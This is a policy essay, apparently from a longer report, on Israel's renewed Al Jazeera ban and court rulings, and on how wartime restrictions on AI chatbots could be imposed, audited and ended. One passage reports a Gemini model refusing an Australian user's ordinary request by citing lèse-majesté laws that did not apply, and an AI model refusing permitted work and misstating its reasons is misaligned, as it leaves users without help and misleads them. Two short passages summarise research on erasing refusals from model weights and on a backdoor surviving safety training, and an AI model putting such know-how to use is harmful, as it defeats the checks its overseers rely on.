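The government renewed the bans on Al Jazeera and Al Mayadeen, a Lebanese channel, in January 2026 and was still renewing them in October. Al Jazeera appealed, saying that it could not answer evidence it had not seen. In June Justice Yechiel Kasher of the Supreme Court agreed that parties should not have to litigate without seeing the evidence, but said that security required it here. He read the secret material and thought the lower court had been right, and the Court recommended that Al Jazeera withdraw its appeal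 (The Seventh Eye). On 31 October, *המחוזי אישר בפעם ה-13 הגבלת שידורי אל-ג'זירה ואל-מיאדין* (Persico, 2026) reported the district court's 13th approval of the bans. The judge held that the evidence showed real harm to state security, so it did not matter that the war had stopped.

The bans stopped the channels' reporters from working in Israel, but in August viewers could still watch both channels by satellite and online, and The Seventh Eye reported that TikTok was ignoring an order to block Al Jazeera's live broadcasts. When seven Supreme Court justices heard the constitutional challenge in July 2025, the Court's president, Yitzhak Amit, remarked that he could open YouTube and watch Al Jazeera in two languages. The state answered that the law still made watching harder, the friction argument that Golovchenko's study of VKontakte supports. The Court does not appear to have ruled yet, more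 than two years after it first ordered the government to respond.

Judges blocked other government moves against the media in 2026. In August the Supreme Court struck down the cabinet's decision to close Army Radio, a military-run station for a general audience. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court strikes down Israeli gov't decision to close Army Radio* quotes Kasher, the judge in the Al Jazeera appeal, as writing that people in power cannot switch off a microphone because they dislike what a broadcaster says. The Seventh Eye reported that in November the Court froze a broadcasting law after the head of Channel 12's news company testified that the communications minister had told him the law would let the prime minister give him instructions by phone. On 2 December the Court cancelled a government boycott of the newspaper *Haaretz*, finding that the boycott had no legal authority, was not supported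 by evidence and involved a conflict of interest. All three cases concerned Israeli outlets and the government's reasons could be challenged, whereas Al Jazeera is foreign and cannot see the evidence against it.

### What remains after a law lapses

If the Knesset lets the law expire at the end of 2027, television companies could carry Al Jazeera again the next day. An AI company that had complied with a similar law by filtering outputs could remove the filter just as quickly, but a model trained to avoid a subject would keep avoiding it until someone retrained or replaced it.

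There is little direct evidence on how long a political restriction lasts in a model, but anyone who has the weights and knows about a refusal can usually remove it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that refusals in 13 open chat models depended largely on one pattern in each model's internal calculations. With the pattern erased, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests.

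Later training for some other purpose may leave a wartime restriction in place, though. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour survived the usual safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers planted it on purpose, so an ordinary refusal may fade more easily. Still, a developer that has forgotten a wartime restriction, or never knew that its training had caused one, has no reason to look for it.

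The restriction also spreads to other companies' products. The Oversight Board points out that a business building on a model can set its own policies but may find it much harder to override a restriction in the model itself. Developers usually shut off a hosted model when they retire it, but people can keep using downloaded copies indefinitely. Because developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, a refusal can also carry over to later models.

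A government should therefore choose the point of control that is easiest to reverse and inspect, and should touch the weights only for a restriction that parliament would be willing to make permanent. Refusing instructions for a nerve agent meets that condition. Hiding where missiles land for three days does not. In order of preference, the options are:

1. Act against the page that published the fact, and leave the model alone.
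2. Have the company exclude the page from its search or use an output filter. It can lift either in a day and keep a record of what it blocked.
3. Have it change the system prompt. This is just as quick to undo, but no record shows which answers the instruction changed.
4. Block the whole service. Everyone can see the block and the government can lift it, but it removes every lawful answer too.
5. Change the model through post-training or, last of all, its training data.

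Filters do not reach downloaded copies of a model, but this matters less for recent military facts. A model's training data is months old, so a copy without web search has no information about where last night's missile landed unless the user shows it a photograph. A greater concern is that officials can impose a filter within minutes, just as the company can lift one. The preference for filters is safe only if other safeguards limit what officials can ask for.

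### Definitions, judges and regulators

A narrow definition stops officials from using a security power against criticism. The Al Jazeera law depends on "harm to state security" but does not define it. At the July 2025 hearing, according to The Seventh Eye, Justice Daphne Barak-Erez asked whether criticism that might cause unrest would count. A rule for chatbots can restrict a specific kind of fact for a set period, such as missile impact locations for 72 hours.

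Enforcers can still stretch a definition. Israeli inspectors seized equipment from the Associated Press, an American news agency, because Al Jazeera used the agency's live feed, and the state later told the Court that this had been a mistake. Parliament can also replace the definition. While drafting the Al Jazeera law, members of three governing parties described it as a first step towards a power to close any outlet, including Israeli ones, without judicial oversight.

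Judges should approve a restriction before it starts, with an exception of a day or two for emergencies. This keeps ministers from deciding cases about criticism of themselves. Egypt's law on website blocking has a useful rule for emergencies. An urgent block is void if investigators do not report it in time, according to Masaar's *Court of Cassation Rules Against Expansive Use of Website Blocking Regulations*. However, the rule only limits blocks made under the statute, and rights groups have counted hundreds of websites that Egypt has blocked without publishing an order.

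The thirteen approvals in Israel do not show that the evidence was good, because the judges heard only one side. Courts can challenge secret evidence. In 2023 India's Supreme Court set aside the government's refusal to renew the licence of MediaOne, a news channel in Kerala, and held that the state could not make national security claims "on the basis of thin air", as Newslaundry's *‘Critical views cannot be termed anti-establishment’* (2023) reports. British courts use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret material and argue against the government on behalf of the excluded party. They could do the same for chatbot users, who would otherwise have no one to represent them in court.

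Courts also fail by ruling late, as in TV Rain's case. Medina (2025), *המשפט הישראלי במלחמת עזה (2023-2025)*, studies the rulings of Israel's Supreme Court on the Gaza war up to April 2025. It finds that the judges solved some specific problems, but only after considerable delay, and almost never ruled on the legality of government policy.

An independent regulator can keep ministers from choosing the targets of enforcement only if ministers do not also choose the regulator. In May 2026, Israel's Supreme Court froze new appointments to the body that oversees commercial television. The American Israelite's *Israel High Court freezes media regulator shake-up over new appointments* reports the attorney general's objection that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had been involved in choosing a candidate who was a witness at Netanyahu's trial. Fixed terms and a nominating committee that includes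 the opposition would make such involvement harder, but legal wording cannot protect against a government that ignores the courts. In July, the cabinet voted to defy a Supreme Court decision about the regulator, according to Arab News' *Israel government says it will defy Supreme Court ruling on media regulator* (2026).

### Expiry dates, registers and notices

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless parliament renews it, so a wartime measure does not stay in force merely because nobody repealed it. The Al Jazeera law had such a clause from the start. The clause forced ministers to defend the law in public several times, but in December 2025 the votes of 22 of the Knesset's 120 members were enough to extend it for two more years. A clause that required 61 votes would at least have made most of the governing coalition attend and vote.

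The expiry date also has to bind chatbot companies, because a company may leave a filter on after the law that required it ends. Removing the filter takes work, and keeping it rarely drives customers away. The company should have to switch the filter off within a day of the law's expiry, delete the list of blocked terms and confirm that it did not use blocked answers to train a model.

A public register of government requests would address informal pressure, which the other safeguards miss because there is no order for a judge or regulator to examine. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose government requests that affect a model's answers, from training through use after release, and to explain how they responded. Google, Meta and X already publish some information about requests to remove posts.

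A register fails if an official makes a request by phone and nobody records it. Requiring the official and the company to file separate entries would help, because a request missing from one list would show up in the other. If neither files an entry, only a leak will reveal the request. In wartime, the register could publish an order's existence and subject at once, and add the details when the 72 hours are over.

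When an answer is forbidden, a notice keeps the user from assuming that the AI has none. In 2024, Meta began telling people when it had removed their posts because of a government request, as its Oversight Board had recommended. An AI company could do the same, but the notice has to come from the filter, because a model's explanations of its own refusals are unreliable. For example, when a user in Australia asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro for a protest flyer about the King of Thailand, it replied that it could not produce content that violated lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to a monarch, although those laws did not apply to the request.

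A notice can also reveal a secret. If it appears only when the service has information about a missile strike, it confirms that the strike happened. It should therefore appear for every question about missile strikes, even when the service has no answer. Notices cannot work for restrictions trained into a model's weights, because there is no blocked answer to trigger them.

### How many prompts an audit needs

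An outside audit can catch a restriction that has spread beyond its terms, regardless of what the company and the government have disclosed. Auditors use matched prompts, which differ only in the detail being tested, such as which government the user wants to criticise. A model may refuse a request once and accept it the next time, so auditors need enough prompts to distinguish a real difference from chance.

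Take the Oversight Board's average refusal rates of 14 and 34 per cent. Suppose an auditor wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of that size, which statisticians call 80 per cent power, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of reporting a gap where none exists. The usual formula for the number of prompts in each group, *n*, is:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.842 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))]² ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

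Here *a* and *b* are the two refusal rates and *p* is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.842 from the 80 per cent power.

- For 14 and 34 per cent, the terms in the bracket are 1.184 and 0.494. Their sum squared is 2.816, and dividing by 0.04 gives 70.4, so the auditor needs 71 prompts per group.
- For 14 and 19 per cent, the terms are 1.029 and 0.441. Their sum squared is 2.160, and dividing by 0.0025 gives 864 prompts per group.

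The second gap is a quarter as wide and takes about 12 times as many prompts to detect, so a government that wanted to influence answers without getting caught would do better with a small change than a large one.

The formula assumes independent prompts, so that knowing one answer doesn't help the auditor predict the next. Related prompts break this assumption. The Board collected about 200 flyers and limericks per model for each group of countries, but these came from only 40 different requests, each repeated five times, and concerned only five countries. A model that refuses the first request for a flyer about the Thai king will probably refuse the other four.

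Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of answers per country and *r* measures how alike the answers within a country are, from 0 to 1. With 40 answers per country and an *r* of 0.1, the multiplier is 4.9. The auditor then needs about 350 answers per group instead of 71, because the 200 answers are equivalent to only about 41 independent ones. Repeating the questions would not solve the problem, because at that *r* five countries can never provide the equivalent of more than 50 independent answers. Twenty countries with five answers each would be enough. The *r* of 0.1 is an assumption, and the true value may be higher, since Claude Sonnet 4 refused far more requests about Taiwan than about the other permissive countries.

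An audit of one government's wartime rule covers only one country, so its prompts have to vary by subject instead. If a filter applies the restriction, the auditor can also run the same prompts with the filter on and off. Any difference beyond chance is then due to the filter, which answers the question of cause that the Board had to leave open.

Audits can raise false alarms and miss real bias. An auditor who tests ten unbiased models at the 5 per cent level has a 40 per cent chance of flagging at least one, so she should publish every test and repeat any that finds bias. If her tests have 80 per cent power, they will also miss one real bias in five, on average. She should use ordinary accounts, because a company that recognises hers could give it better answers than other users get. To find omissions, she must check answers against a list of facts, because counting refusals misses them.

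### A wartime rule, before and after

Suppose a country under missile attack wants to stop chatbots from helping the enemy correct its aim. A ministry in a hurry might propose this:

> During the emergency, AI services shall not provide information that could harm national security or public morale. The minister may direct providers to prevent such answers.

The rule would cover missile impact sites, but it would also cover an accurate answer about soldiers who have no winter boots. The minister could send his directions privately, and the emergency has no fixed end. A cautious company would probably train its model to avoid the war. With the safeguards, the same rule might read:

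For 72 hours after a missile strike, this model rule bars AI services from disclosing the impact site to users in the country, unless the authorities have published it. The rule does not restrict any other statement about the war, the armed forces or the government. Providers may comply only through search settings or an output filter, not by training a model to comply. The communications regulator may apply the rule to a provider by an order that a judge has approved. In an emergency the regulator may act first, but the order is void after 48 hours unless a judge confirms it. A special advocate must argue for users at every hearing. No minister may instruct the regulator, and a committee on which the opposition holds half the seats nominates its members for a single fixed term. When a user asks where a missile landed, the service must show a notice that identifies the order and gives the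 time the restriction ends, whether or not the service has an answer. An official who asks a provider to change its answers must enter the request in a public register within 24 hours, and the provider must make its own entry. The register withholds locations until the 72 hours have passed. Providers must keep a record of blocked answers, without users' names, for two years. Independent auditors must test the service every month with the filter on and off, using enough varied prompts to detect a gap of five percentage points, and publish all their results. The rule expires after six months, but Parliament may renew it by a majority of all its members after the regulator has published a report on its use. When the rule expires, providers must switch off the filter within 24 hours.

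The second version is slower and more expensive. A small company might struggle with the records and audits, but exempting small services would leave a gap the enemy could use. The rule covers only users inside the country, so an analyst abroad could still ask the chatbot, and the regulator would have to get the original post taken down quickly. But a resident who asked about a strike would learn on the first night that an order was holding back the answer, and could get it on the fourth day.

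Clauses 3 and 8 are the weakest. A judge may approve every order the security services request, and a frightened parliament may renew the rule every six months for years, as the Knesset renewed the Al Jazeera law. But because of clause 2, the restrictions would not remain in the models once parliament let the rule lapse.
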